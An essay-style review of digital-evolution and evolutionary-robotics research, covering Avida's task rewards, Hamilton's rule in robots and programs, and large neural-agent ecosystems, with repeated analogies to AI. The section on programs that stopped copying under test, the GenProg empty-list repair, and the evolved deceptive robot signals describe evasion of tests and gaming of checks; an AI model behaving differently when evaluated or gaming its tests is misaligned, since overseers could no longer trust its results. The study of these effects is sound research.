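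Zaman and colleagues rewarded hard operations no more than easy ones, and hosts began with only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. A host could escape infection by switching to an operation that local parasites did not perform. But each parasite came to perform four or five operations, including ones that hosts had abandoned, so returning to an old operation offered little protection. Hosts that switched to new operations usually had to take up harder ones.

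To test this explanation, Zaman and colleagues removed the diverse populations. They picked a single host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then a single parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. The hosts were no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites. With only one parasite present at a time, hosts could return to old operations without much risk of infection, because the earlier parasites that exploited those operations were gone.

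Predators are an intermediate case. Researchers can include an attack instruction that kills a neighbour and gives the attacker some of the victim's resources, but mutation and selection produce the programs that use it. According to Fortuna and colleagues, predators evolve from prey when mutation puts this instruction into their code.

Tierra's parasites needed access to other programs' code, so letting programs copy themselves does not always produce parasites. Their absence from standard Avida does not show that exploitation is rare where it is possible, because Avida's designers had made this kind of exploitation impossible. Applying either result to AI systems would require knowing what one system can take from another and whether taking it helps the system spread.

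### Programs that stopped copying under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving systems surprised them. In one case, Ofria was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates. Programs can become more robust to mutation, but they can also evolve to perform tasks and so replicate faster. He wanted to study only the first effect, so he tried to prevent replication rates from rising.

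So he had the system pause at every mutation and run the mutant in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and returned the rest to the population. Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to climb.

Ofria found that the test always supplied the same input numbers, whereas inputs in the main environment varied. Programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test's numbers. The test measured their replication rate as zero, so the system kept them, and they then replicated quickly in the main environment.

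This does not require anything like an intention to deceive. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) describes instructions in Avida that skip the next instruction, or jump elsewhere in the program, depending on a stored number. That number can come from the input, so the same code can follow different paths in different environments, though it always follows the same path when the inputs are identical. If a mutation happened to make a fast program stall on the test's numbers, that program survived the test while other fast programs did not.

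Ofria then gave the test random inputs from the same distribution as the main environment. Replication rates kept rising, though less. Programs now used the randomness to perform rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and afterwards it benefited from the task about half the time. If the task doubled its speed, it would replicate about 1.5 times as fast on average as without it. As Lehman and colleagues describe the test, it ran only when a mutation occurred, so a mutant that passed could leave exact copies that were never tested.

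The two failures have different causes. Fixed inputs allowed a program to behave differently in the test than outside it. With random inputs, a program did not need to do this, because it could pass a single trial by luck. Running each mutant many times would have made passing by luck much harder, but would not have stopped programs from behaving differently when the inputs were fixed. A minimum replication rate would have caught programs that stopped replicating completely, but not ones that slowed to their parent's speed on the test inputs.

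Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication along each line of descent in the main population and removing any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. The measurement now covered the behaviour that produced offspring, so a program could not score well on it and still replicate faster. Ofria could wait for that evidence because a fast program did little damage before he removed it, whereas developers often test an AI model before release because they cannot wait for evidence of how it behaves afterwards.

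The case shows that selection on a test can favour variants that do well on the test and keep the behaviour it was supposed to remove. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions and were looking for surprises. The pressure in Ofria's experiment was also unusually strong, because the test targeted the trait that made programs spread. If an undesirable trait gave no advantage outside the test, selection would not favour variants that hid it once they had passed.

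### Task rewards and AI benchmarks

Avida's rewards resemble the selection of AI models by benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems that developers use to compare them. In both cases, people define the tasks and give each one a weight. Variants that do well get a larger share of a limited resource, which is processor time in Avida and may be money, users or further development for AI models. The EQU experiment is informative about such systems because it varied only the rewards. It shows that a heavily weighted task can displace lighter ones, and that rewards for intermediate abilities can decide whether a harder one appears.

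Avida's tasks, however, are unusually hard to fake. The inputs are random and all 32 digits have to be right, so a program can hardly earn the reward for EQU without computing it. Many tests are easier to satisfy in unintended ways. Lehman and colleagues describe a case involving GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and favouring the versions that pass the most tests. Given a sorting program with a bug, GenProg made it return an empty list every time, because the tests checked only that the output was in order. Benchmarks for coding agents can have similar gaps.

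Avida resembles modern AI much less in how its programs change. Each program has a few dozen to a few hundred instructions, and many of them are essential to its behaviour. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, the first program that could perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed that ability. A small change to one weight of a language model rarely has such an effect.

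Avida's programs also learn nothing from data. The numbers they read are random, and a program passes on only its code, so every improvement has to begin as a copying error. The failure of populations rewarded only for EQU is therefore weak evidence about what a model could learn from a single training objective. Gradient descent can make progress from small reductions in error long before a model gets an answer fully right, whereas an Avida program with 31 of 32 digits correct earned nothing.

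An Avida run also produces far more variants than an AI company compares before a release. At the mutation rates Lenski and colleagues used, about one in five of the ancestor's offspring would carry a mutation, and a single population of 3,600 went through millions of genotypes. A company choosing among a handful of finished models is much less likely to select a rare variant that passes a test for the wrong reason. This is less reassuring if the company uses the test's results to train the model, because gradient descent can then push the weights towards passing even if no such variant arises by chance.

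## Altruism and deception in evolved robots and in Avida

Researchers have used both neural agents and self-replicating programs to study when selection favours individuals that reduce their own fitness to help others. The two kinds of population store behaviour differently and reproduce differently, so a result that holds for both probably doesn't depend on how either one does so. The neural agents were small foraging robots, mostly simulated. The self-replicating programs were Avida's, with added instructions for giving resources to a neighbour. Some of the robots also evolved to mislead each other.

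### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection can favour costly help if enough of the benefit goes to relatives. According to his rule, helping spreads when

r × b > c

where c is the helper's loss in reproductive success, b is the recipient's gain and r is their relatedness.

Suppose a robot finds a food item. It can keep the item and earn 1 point, or share it and give 4 points to the rest of its group, so c is 1 and b is 4. If relatedness, r, is 0.75, then r × b is 3, which is more than c, and sharing spreads. If r is 0, sharing dies out. The threshold is r = c/b, which here is 0.25.

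A robot with a gene for sharing loses a point each time it shares, but some of the points it gives away go to other robots with the gene. If the shared points were spread evenly over the whole population, robots with and without the gene would gain equally, and the gene would not become more common. Sharing helps the gene spread only to the extent that other carriers receive more than an even share of the points, which is why biologists measure relatedness against the population average.

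Biologists still argue about the theory behind the rule. Its central quantity, inclusive fitness, counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) attribute to misunderstanding recent claims that inclusive fitness fails to predict the outcome of selection and cannot explain extreme altruism in social insects. Experiments with animals rarely settle such arguments because nobody can measure the costs and benefits precisely, even in simple societies, but experimenters can set them when they use robots.

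### Robots that could share food

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a white wall. Each robot had a neural network with 33 weights. Two of its outputs set the wheel speeds, and a third determined whether the robot kept or shared an item it had delivered. The robot earned c points for each item it kept. When it shared an item, it earned nothing and the other seven robots split b points equally.

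Each population had 200 groups, or 1,600 robots, and evolved for 500 generations from random weights. A robot's chance of passing on its weights was proportional to its points. Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness with five values of c/b and ran 20 populations for each combination, 500 in all.

They set relatedness by mixing clones. In one treatment, each group contained seven copies of one robot and one copy of another, so two members picked at random were identical 75% of the time. If G is this chance within a group and P is the chance for two robots picked from the whole population, then

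r = (G − P) / (1 − P).

With 200 groups, P is only about 0.003, so r comes to 0.749.

At the start, robots shared about half of the items they delivered. By the end, they shared nearly all of them when r was greater than c/b, and almost none when it was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing stayed close to half on average, but populations differed much more from each other. Chance alone would produce this result, because neither keeping nor sharing had an advantage.

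Derivations of Hamilton's rule usually assume that mutations have small effects and act independently. The robots evolved to share under exactly the conditions the rule predicted, even though many of their mutations did not meet these assumptions. Waibel and colleagues tested medium-sized mutations in two of the treatments and found that 40 to 44% of them changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. In almost 60% of cases, the effect of one mutation depended on whether the robot also carried another.

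*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes these robots as a quantitative confirmation of Hamilton's rule, but the confirmation covers only a simple case. A shared item was worth the same however many other robots were sharing, whereas in nature the value of help often depends on what others do. The experiment shows that evolving networks can find the behaviour the rule predicts when someone has fixed the costs and benefits, but not how to work these out when nobody has.

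Relatedness also matters less when helping benefits the helper. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes groups of ten robots that pushed tokens. Moving a large token took at least two robots and gave every group member a point. A small token gave a point only to the robot that pushed it. With only large tokens, robots evolved to cooperate to push them in all 20 populations. With both sizes, unrelated robots pushed the small tokens, while clones mostly pushed the large ones. Pushing a large token took more effort than pushing a small one and earned each pusher no more points, so an unrelated robot did better by leaving the large tokens to others.

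*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* later reported a similar result for pairs of robots. Helping reached high rates when each robot's partner was its clone, but stayed very low in all ten simulations with unrelated partners. Unrelated robots helped less often than they did by accident when they could not see their partner, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

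### Signals that inform and signals that mislead

Robots can also help each other by sharing information. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, gave simulated robots blue lights that other robots could see. Each colony of ten searched an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost a point for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. Switching on the blue light carried no penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked being pushed away.

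Each robot's neural network had 30 weights, which were random at first. Each population had 100 colonies, made up of either clones or unrelated robots, and evolved for 500 generations. The parents of each new generation were either the 200 best robots out of 1,000 (individual selection) or all the robots from the 20 best colonies (colony selection). Floreano and colleagues ran 20 populations for each of the four combinations of relatedness and selection level, then repeated the experiment with the blue lights disabled.

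| Colony members | Selection acts on | Signals that evolved | Performance compared with robots without blue light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Honest | Higher |
| Clones | Individuals | Honest | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Honest | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Deceptive | Lower |

Among clones under colony selection, honest signals took two forms, and selection did not always produce the better one. In 12 populations, robots lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Robots that signalled food scored about 260 points on average, against 197 for those that signalled poison. None of these populations switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have done worse.

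Clones under colony selection also gave the most consistent warnings. In populations that signalled poison, these robots lit up 82% of the time when they detected it, compared with 18% for clones under individual selection and 24% for unrelated robots under colony selection.

Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up away from the food in all 20 populations, but in 17 of them the robots were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved before the deception. At first, robots lit up at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so there was more blue light there and approaching the light helped other robots find food. A robot that lit up elsewhere could then draw competitors away. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect once the light had become misleading.

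Colony selection probably made unrelated robots honest because misleading the others lowered the colony's score, on which every member's reproduction depended. But with the lights disabled, these robots performed worst of the four groups, probably because poor foragers in a high-scoring colony were as likely to reproduce as good foragers.

A robot can also gain by withholding information. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied unrelated robots under individual selection in a similar arena. They first made the robots emit blue light at random half of the time. Because robots gathered at the food, the light was a useful guide to it, and after nine generations the robots were attracted to the light. The researchers then ran new populations in which the use of the light could evolve.

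To measure how much the light revealed, they divided a robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by how much blue light each contained. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of time the food lay in each rank, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4.

The measure I is 0 when blue light provides no information about the direction of the food, and 1 when it always indicates the direction exactly. In the populations where light use could evolve, I peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. The value would be about the same if food lay in the brightest quarter 50% of the time and in the other three quarters 20%, 20% and 10% of the time. Robots then evolved to use the light less, especially near food, and I declined until about generation 46.

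The information that the robots' light gave about the location of food never fell to zero. Over the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half of the time they were there. Mitri and colleagues explain this by a loss of selection pressure. As the light revealed less, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near food attracted fewer competitors and did less harm to the robot that did it. Eventually mutation produced new signallers about as fast as selection removed them. When the researchers cut mutation and recombination rates a hundredfold after generation 250, robots lit up near food a third less often. The light did not become less informative, however, because the robots foraged better and more of them crowded around the food.

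That experiment did not vary relatedness. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011) later did so in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, and found that unrelated robots produced unreliable signals, while highly related robots reliably indicated where the food was. Signalling frequency was a poor guide to reliability, so counting signals would not have identified the populations with reliable signals.

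"Deceptive" here describes a signal's effect on the robots that respond to it. A network with 30 weights has no representation of what another robot believes. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on the study of animal behaviour, concludes from the experiment that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge in very simple systems. It argues that comparisons should therefore be based on how complex the deception is, or how little it depends on context. The robots' deception was minimal by that standard, since it involved one light in one kind of arena. An AI model that changed how it misled a user depending on what the user knew would be doing something much more complex, and the robots are weak evidence about how that might arise.

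### Donations between Avida programs

*Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) added donation instructions to Avida. A program that donated lost 5 units of energy and gave a neighbour 50, which let the neighbour run its code faster and so reproduce sooner. Each program could make up to 100 donations. Every run began with 3,600 copies of a program that only copied itself, and each offspring combined code from two parents. Fitness was implicit because nobody scored the programs for donating, although the researchers had fixed how much energy each donation took and gave.

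Hamilton's rule predicts that selection will favor donating when relatedness is above 5/50, or 0.1. A parent and its offspring share about half their code by descent, so their relatedness is roughly 0.5, and the benefit weighted by relatedness is 25 units, compared with the 5 units the donor loses. When programs could acquire an instruction that donated to an adjacent parent or offspring, they evolved to use it nearly 100 times each.

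Selection did not favour donating to random neighbours. Programs executed the instruction to do so less often than a control instruction with no effect, even though neighbours in Avida are often related. This is probably because neighbours also compete for the same cells, so a recipient's extra offspring may displace the donor's own relatives. Such competition could also explain why Clune and colleagues needed a benefit at least about three times the donor's loss to get similar results, when a relatedness of 0.5 would require only twice the loss.

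Clune and colleagues then tested whether selection favours more accurate ways of choosing recipients than kinship, since a relative may not have inherited the donation gene. They added an instruction that donated only to neighbours whose code differed from the donor's by fewer than 15 edits, where an edit changes, inserts or deletes one instruction. About 35% of the earlier donations to kin had gone to programs outside this limit. Programs evolved to use the new instruction about 90 times each, and the kin instruction fewer than ten times.

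Detecting the donation gene itself would be even more accurate. Biologists call such a gene a green beard, after a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone who has one. Clune and colleagues added an instruction that donated only to programs that had used the same instruction at least once. To their surprise, donation by similarity still outcompeted it. A program had to donate only once to qualify for help, so programs that gave once and then stopped did better than more generous ones.

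When the researchers raised the number of donations a program had to make to qualify, programs evolved to meet the new requirement but hardly exceeded it. The green-beard instruction outcompeted the alternatives only when the requirement was 100, the maximum the system allowed.

They finally tried an instruction that donated only to programs that gave exactly as often as the donor. A program that gave less lost its previous partners, so cheating was no longer an advantage. Donations rose almost to the maximum and stayed there for thousands of generations. Donors and recipients differed by 53 edits on average, compared with 14 for donations to kin, so programs were helping others that shared the gene but little else.

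The result for the fixed requirement is more relevant to AI. If agents dealt only with others that had passed a test of cooperativeness, selection would favour agents that passed, but not necessarily ones that cooperated more than the test required. Matching each partner's level of cooperation would give a stronger incentive to cooperate, but an agent would need accurate information about how its partners behave. Avida supplied that information, and Clune and colleagues think organisms are unlikely to have evolved a gene that does the same.

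Kin selection can also produce more extreme sacrifices. In a 2019 Avida study by Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria, self-destruction could evolve in programs through kin selection alone. It was more beneficial when it gave resources to nearby kin than when it injured unrelated competitors.

In 2007, Knoester, McKinley and Ofria used group selection to produce populations of Avida programs that could elect a leader. Electing a leader requires coordination but not necessarily sacrifice, so this result is less directly comparable to the robot experiments than the donation studies are.

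### What the agreement supports

Relatedness had similar effects in the robots and the Avida programs, even though the robots had neural networks and an explicit score while the programs had lists of instructions and no score for helping. In both, costly help evolved only when enough of the benefit went to others with the same gene. Who receives the benefit therefore seems to matter more here than whether network weights or program instructions control behaviour. The evidence on the level of selection is stronger for robots. Floreano and colleagues directly compared individual and colony selection in robots, whereas Knoester and colleagues show only that group selection can produce coordination in Avida.

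Floreano and Keller conclude that the same general rules apply to robots and living organisms. Hamilton's rule gives reason to expect this, because it has no term for how an individual stores or computes its behaviour. But in both the robot and Avida experiments, the researchers built in a way to help and fixed its cost and benefit. The agreement is therefore good evidence about what happens when help has a known cost and known recipients, but weak evidence about how often AI systems will face such choices.

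The robots' simplicity is a more serious limit. Those in the sharing experiment could not remember past encounters, so they could not return a favour or refuse to help a cheat. Floreano and colleagues note that sophisticated communication occurs mostly among kin, with humans as an exception, and suggest that reciprocity and reputation may explain the exception. Language-model agents can keep records of their partners, so they could cooperate in these ways even when relatedness is low.

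The robot evidence is limited in a different way, because Floreano and colleagues defined fitness explicitly. They chose whether to score individuals or colonies, as a developer can choose whether to score one agent or a whole team. The results are therefore more informative about training and testing that people control than about an open environment where nobody chooses the level of selection.

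### Relatedness between copies of one model

Relatedness between instances of one AI model depends on the rest of the population, so it can be below 1 even though their weights are identical. Suppose that half of all agents run on model A and half on model B, and that they work in randomly mixed teams. About half of an A instance's teammates have exactly the same weights as it does (G = 0.5), but so does half of the population (P = 0.5), so relatedness is 0. If each team contained only one model, G would be 1 and P would still be 0.5, so relatedness would be 1.

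If every agent ran on the same model, G and P would both be 1, and the formula would give 0/0. Relatedness in the weights would be undefined because selection cannot act on identical weights.

Relatedness could still matter for the notes that agents pass on. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* points out that inclusive fitness usually, but not always, refers to genes. It describes robots that learn from each other and can reduce their own chance of survival to help those with which they share information. If the same applies to AI agents, two instances of different models with the same notes could be more closely related, in terms of those notes, than two instances of one model with different notes.

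High relatedness alone does not produce helping. In the sharing experiment, clones began by sharing about half their food, as unrelated robots did, and shared nearly all of it only after generations of selection. Instances of one AI model may already help each other for other reasons, such as having learned from human text to be helpful. For kin selection to add to this, the model's variants would have to differ in how much they help their own copies, and that help would have to affect which variant developers keep. This could happen if a developer tested each variant as a team of identical agents and kept the variant whose team scored highest.

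## Ecosystems of thousands of neural agents without rewards

In several simulated ecosystems, hundreds or thousands of neural agents live in one continuous world and reproduce, without a score, once they have gathered enough energy. In contrast, the robots that evolved to share food or mislead each other reproduced according to a score, and researchers decided which robots shared a group.

### PolyWorld

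Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes PolyWorld, an early example from 1994. It is a flat world where food grows and simple polygonal organisms search for it. Each organism sees a strip of coloured pixels, drawn from its own position, and a neural network turns that strip into actions. Seven output neurons each control one behaviour: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, changing the width of the field of view, or lighting up the front of the body. Every behaviour uses energy, and eating restores it. An organism that dies becomes food for others.

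PolyWorld's genes set the number of neurons and how densely groups of neurons connect, but not the connection weights. The weights start at random values and change throughout life by Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at its two ends are both active or both inactive. Each organism therefore has to learn its weights, whereas organisms in the later systems inherit theirs.

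Yaeger wanted survival to be the only test, but a random population could not always replace its dead. Until a population could sustain itself by mating, the simulator added organisms, partly by breeding those with the best scores for eating, mating, moving, living out their lifespan and dying with energy to spare. Some runs never needed these additions, while others depended on them throughout.

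The larger runs had just over 300 organisms with up to about 200 neurons each, and took about a week to reach 500 generations. In some populations, organisms ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate. In others, they circled the edge of the world. In still others, they barely moved, and they mated with, killed and ate their neighbours.

Yaeger called these last organisms "indolent cannibals". Their seemingly predatory behaviour still evolved when he stopped dead organisms from turning into food, so he concluded that its main benefit was having mates nearby. The cannibals were most common in early runs, when parents didn't have to supply their offspring's energy, and became rare once parents had to.

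### Restraint around a shared food supply

In most neuroevolution, the experimenter resets the environment for each generation, so agents can't damage the environment their descendants will live in. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) removed these resets and ran up to 1,000 agents on a grid of 200 by 400 cells for a million time steps.

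Food mostly grows next to other food. In the most fertile part of the grid, an empty cell beside existing food is about forty times as likely to grow food as an isolated cell. An agent that eats the last item in a patch therefore prevents most regrowth there.

Each agent sees a square of 15 by 15 cells. Its recurrent network has 2,445 parameters and carries some information from one time step to the next, which gives the agent a small memory. The agent starts with 3 units of energy, the most it can hold. It loses 0.025 units per step and gains 1 for each item it eats. Whenever it has kept its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, it produces a copy of itself with slightly altered weights.

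Without food, an agent's initial energy lasts 3/0.025 = 120 steps, so it has to eat to reproduce. It dies after 200 steps below the threshold or once it passes the age of 650, so even a perfectly fed agent has at most four offspring. Eating more than it needs to stay above the threshold does not increase that number, so restraint reduces an agent's reproduction less than it would if every additional meal helped it reproduce.

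Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations, because food and population could both grow exponentially. Hamon and colleagues adjusted the settings to find a stable world, and most of their analysis concerns one of the two runs that survived. In that run the population grew and ate most of the food, leaving patches mainly in the corners of the map. Food and population then rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey. Some agents travelled long distances and ate whatever they came across, while others stayed beside a patch and waited for it to spread.

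To see whether individual agents adjusted to the supply, the researchers took 50 from the end of the run and placed each one alone in small test worlds with different amounts of food. They switched off reproduction and regrowth and measured greed as

G = C / T,

where T is the number of 20-step periods in which the agent had food in view and C is the number of those periods in which it ate. An agent that saw food in ten periods and ate in four would have a greed of 0.4. Nine of the 50 agents were significantly greedier when food was scarce than when it was plentiful.

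At the 5% significance level, chance would produce two or three differences among 50 agents, and not all in the same direction, so the nine differences are unlikely to be noise. But all nine came from one run, and the agents may be close relatives that inherited a single strategy. In the other surviving run, agents removed every patch from the map, and nearly all of them were travellers for most of the run. Restraint seems to depend on whether any patches survive the first boom, and that differed between two runs with the same settings.

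The nine agents' weights did not change during the tests, so their networks must have responded to what they sensed. Hamon and colleagues did not test how much these responses depended on memory. When they allowed agents to reproduce in the test worlds, average consumption per agent rose. In the food-rich world, the group later slowed down again and spread out.

Leaving food uneaten can benefit the agent itself, which may eat the larger patch later. It can also benefit the agent's offspring, because newborns appear on their parent's cell. Hamon and colleagues proposed this kin selection as a question for future experiments but did not test it. A test would have to separate the two benefits, for example by moving newborns to random places on the map. An agent could still return to food it had left, but its offspring would no longer be there to share it.

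### Sixty thousand agents and a fixed amount of biomass

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations on grids of up to about a million cells, with more than 60,000 agents in the largest runs. Each agent has its own neural network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. The networks have no memory, so an agent's action depends only on what it senses at that moment and on chance.

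An agent can take nine actions: rest, turn left, turn right, step forward, attack, eat one of three resources (water, energy or biomass), or reproduce. Water flows downhill, and energy grows slowly on biomass that no agent has eaten. The total amount of biomass never changes. Every agent's body contains a fixed amount of it, and a parent has to collect an extra portion for its child. When an agent dies, everything it carried returns to the cell where it stood.

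### How large a mutation is

At each birth the simulator copies the parent's weights and adds random noise to every one of them, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Whether that is large depends on the weights. Bejjani and colleagues set the first generation's weights by Kaiming initialisation, a standard recipe that gives smaller random weights to units with more inputs. In its usual form, the standard deviation for a unit with n inputs is √(2/n). A unit in a 64-unit layer therefore starts with weights of typical size

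√(2/64) ≈ 0.18,

and one mutation shifts each of them by about 0.03/0.18, or 17% of that size.

A child is thus recognisably similar to its parent, although none of its weights are identical. Independent changes partly cancel out, so k generations of mutation without selection move a weight by about 0.03 × √k. After about 35 generations this reaches 0.18, which is as much noise as the starting weights contained. Selection has to preserve useful behaviour against that drift.

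The researchers also varied the mutation noise on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Agents evolved to forage on land in at least three of four runs at every setting from 0.006 to about 0.08, or roughly 3% to 45% of the size of a starting weight. These percentages apply best to the start of a run, because weights may grow as mutations accumulate. At 0.003 mutations supplied too little of the variation that Lewontin's account of evolution requires, and populations adapted too slowly and died out. They also died out at 0.3, where Lewontin's requirement of heredity failed because the noise in a single birth is larger than the original weights and a child inherits little of its parent's behaviour.

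### Finding the way back to water

Bejjani and colleagues first asked whether agents could evolve to gather food far from water. One of their maps is a beach, with sea on one side and dry land on the other. They compared agents that could sense only their own state and the resources in their cell with agents that also had a compass.

In a typical run without a compass, agents multiplied in the sea, and some wandered onto land, failed to find their way back and died. Their bodies carried biomass out of the water. By step 50,000 this had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land, and the sea could support fewer and fewer agents. The last agent died at about step 185,000, with almost all the biomass on the beach.

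A typical population of agents with a compass shrank in the same way at first. At around step 150,000, some agents began to travel inland, eat and return to the sea, which the paper calls mining. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population survived to the end of the run at two million steps. An agent senses both its water and its direction, so it could make these trips without memory by heading inland while it has plenty of water and turning back when it runs low.

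The researchers counted a run as mining if the uneaten biomass on land fell at least 10% from its peak. They ran each condition four times.

| Width of world in cells | With compass: runs with mining | With compass: runs that died out | Without compass: runs with mining | Without compass: runs that died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
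| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Larger worlds also delayed extinction. Populations without a compass lasted at most 90,000 steps in worlds 128 cells wide, at most 185,000 at a width of 256, and between 280,000 and 1,085,000 at 512. In another 192 runs, the extinction rate was about 25 times higher at a width of 128 than at 512.

The compass helped less where there was no simple route to water. On an island, walking far enough east or west always leads to water, and all four populations with a compass mined and survived, as did three of the four without one. Around a lake, where a wrong turn leads further inland, two of the four populations with a compass died out.

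Mining was more reliable in large worlds but less thorough. The first fall in biomass on land was 11 to 16% in the largest worlds with a compass, compared with 51 to 73% in those 128 cells wide. The land probably extends further from the sea in a larger world, so agents that stay near the shore clear a smaller share of it.

### Why large populations did better

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They divided the same total area and number of starting agents among four worlds 512 cells wide, sixteen 256 cells wide, or sixty-four 128 cells wide. When agents had a compass, mining evolved in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but it was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out. They concluded that size changes the ecological dynamics, perhaps because a large world maintains more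 variety.

The comparison does rule out simple averaging, but a large world might still succeed just because it offers more chances. Suppose that a region 128 cells wide has a 20% chance of producing miners. A world 512 cells wide contains sixteen such regions, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97%.

Miners from that region can then spread to the others, which they could not do if the regions were sixty-four separate small worlds. On this account, a large world helps because it allows many independent attempts and lets the successful ones spread, even if mining is no easier to discover in any given part of it.

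Size also helps a population survive until a useful mutation appears, according to Aaron Walsman, who led the study. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where he works, he says a larger population is less likely to be wiped out by something harmful early on, so it has time to recover.

In a world 256 cells wide, populations that started with 128 to 8,192 agents converged on similar sizes within 50,000 steps, because the available resources limited their growth. They also mined about equally often. Spreading the initial biomass over more of the map, however, raised the maximum population and made mining more consistent.

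Larger worlds also made up for poorly chosen network sizes. At a width of 256, every population with a network of about 8,000 parameters died out, as did half of those with about 78,000. At a width of 512, populations with either network mined in every run. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the small network has fewer good solutions available, while the large one has more possibilities for random mutation to search through. A bigger population makes more attempts in either case.

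### Sight, foraging and killing

A second experiment took place in an ocean without land. Some agents could see a square of 7 by 7 cells around them. The others, which the paper calls blind, had only the compass and the resource sensors. All agents could attack. An attack killed every agent in a 3 by 3 square in front of the attacker and left the victims' resources where they had stood.

| Width of world in cells | Average population, sighted | Average population, blind | Ratio | Biomass inside agents, sighted | Biomass inside agents, blind |
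|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 2.8 | 37% | 15% |
| 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 2.2 | 37% | 19% |
| 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 1.7 | 38% | 25% |
| 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 1.3 | 41% | 35% |

Sighted agents spent less time moving and more time eating, and their populations varied less from run to run. Their advantage grew with the size of the world, mainly because blind agents did worse in large ones. Sighted agents occupied 6 to 7% of the cells at every size, while the share occupied by blind agents fell from about 5% in the smallest of these worlds to about 2% in the largest. The tendency of blind agents to cluster in the corners probably explains some of this decline. Every world has four corners, so a larger world has more open water that agents in the corners hardly use.

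At a width of 512, agents that could see only the 3 by 3 area around them behaved much like blind ones. Populations were about the same size with a 9 by 9 view as with a 7 by 7 view, perhaps because an agent without memory can do little with information about distant cells.

Sighted agents killed an average of about 0.75 other agents per attack at every world size, which the paper describes as a success rate of about 75%. An attack covers nine cells and can kill several agents, so this average can exceed 1, as it did in two runs with blind agents. More than a quarter of the sighted agents' attacks may therefore have killed no agents.

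For blind agents, the average ranged from 0.24 kills per attack in the largest worlds to 0.85 in those 128 cells wide. Bejjani and colleagues saw in recordings that high kill rates sometimes occurred where blind agents had crowded together, so that almost any attack would hit one, and the high values are therefore not evidence that the agents could aim. Sighted agents almost never formed such crowds, and may have evolved to avoid each other. The researchers caution that these confounding factors make it hard to determine the cause.

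Sighted agents had better aim than blind ones, but they attacked less often and killed less overall. At a width of 512, sighted agents attacked on 1.5% of their steps and blind ones on 4.5%. Multiplying attacks by kills per attack gives about 1.1 kills per hundred steps of an agent's life with sight, and about 1.7 without it. These figures are approximate because they are products of averages, but the contrast is similar in the largest worlds.

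### Whether predation was discovered or supplied

Bejjani and colleagues gave their agents an attack action, so the agents could evolve when to attack but did not invent killing itself. Yaeger had similarly given his PolyWorld organisms a fighting neuron, and he wrote that he had designed predation into the system from the beginning.

Selection mostly reduced the use of the attack action. An agent choosing at random among nine actions would attack about 11% of the time, but sighted agents evolved to attack only 1 to 2% of the time, mostly when another agent was in range. Describing these populations as having evolved predators leaves out this decline.

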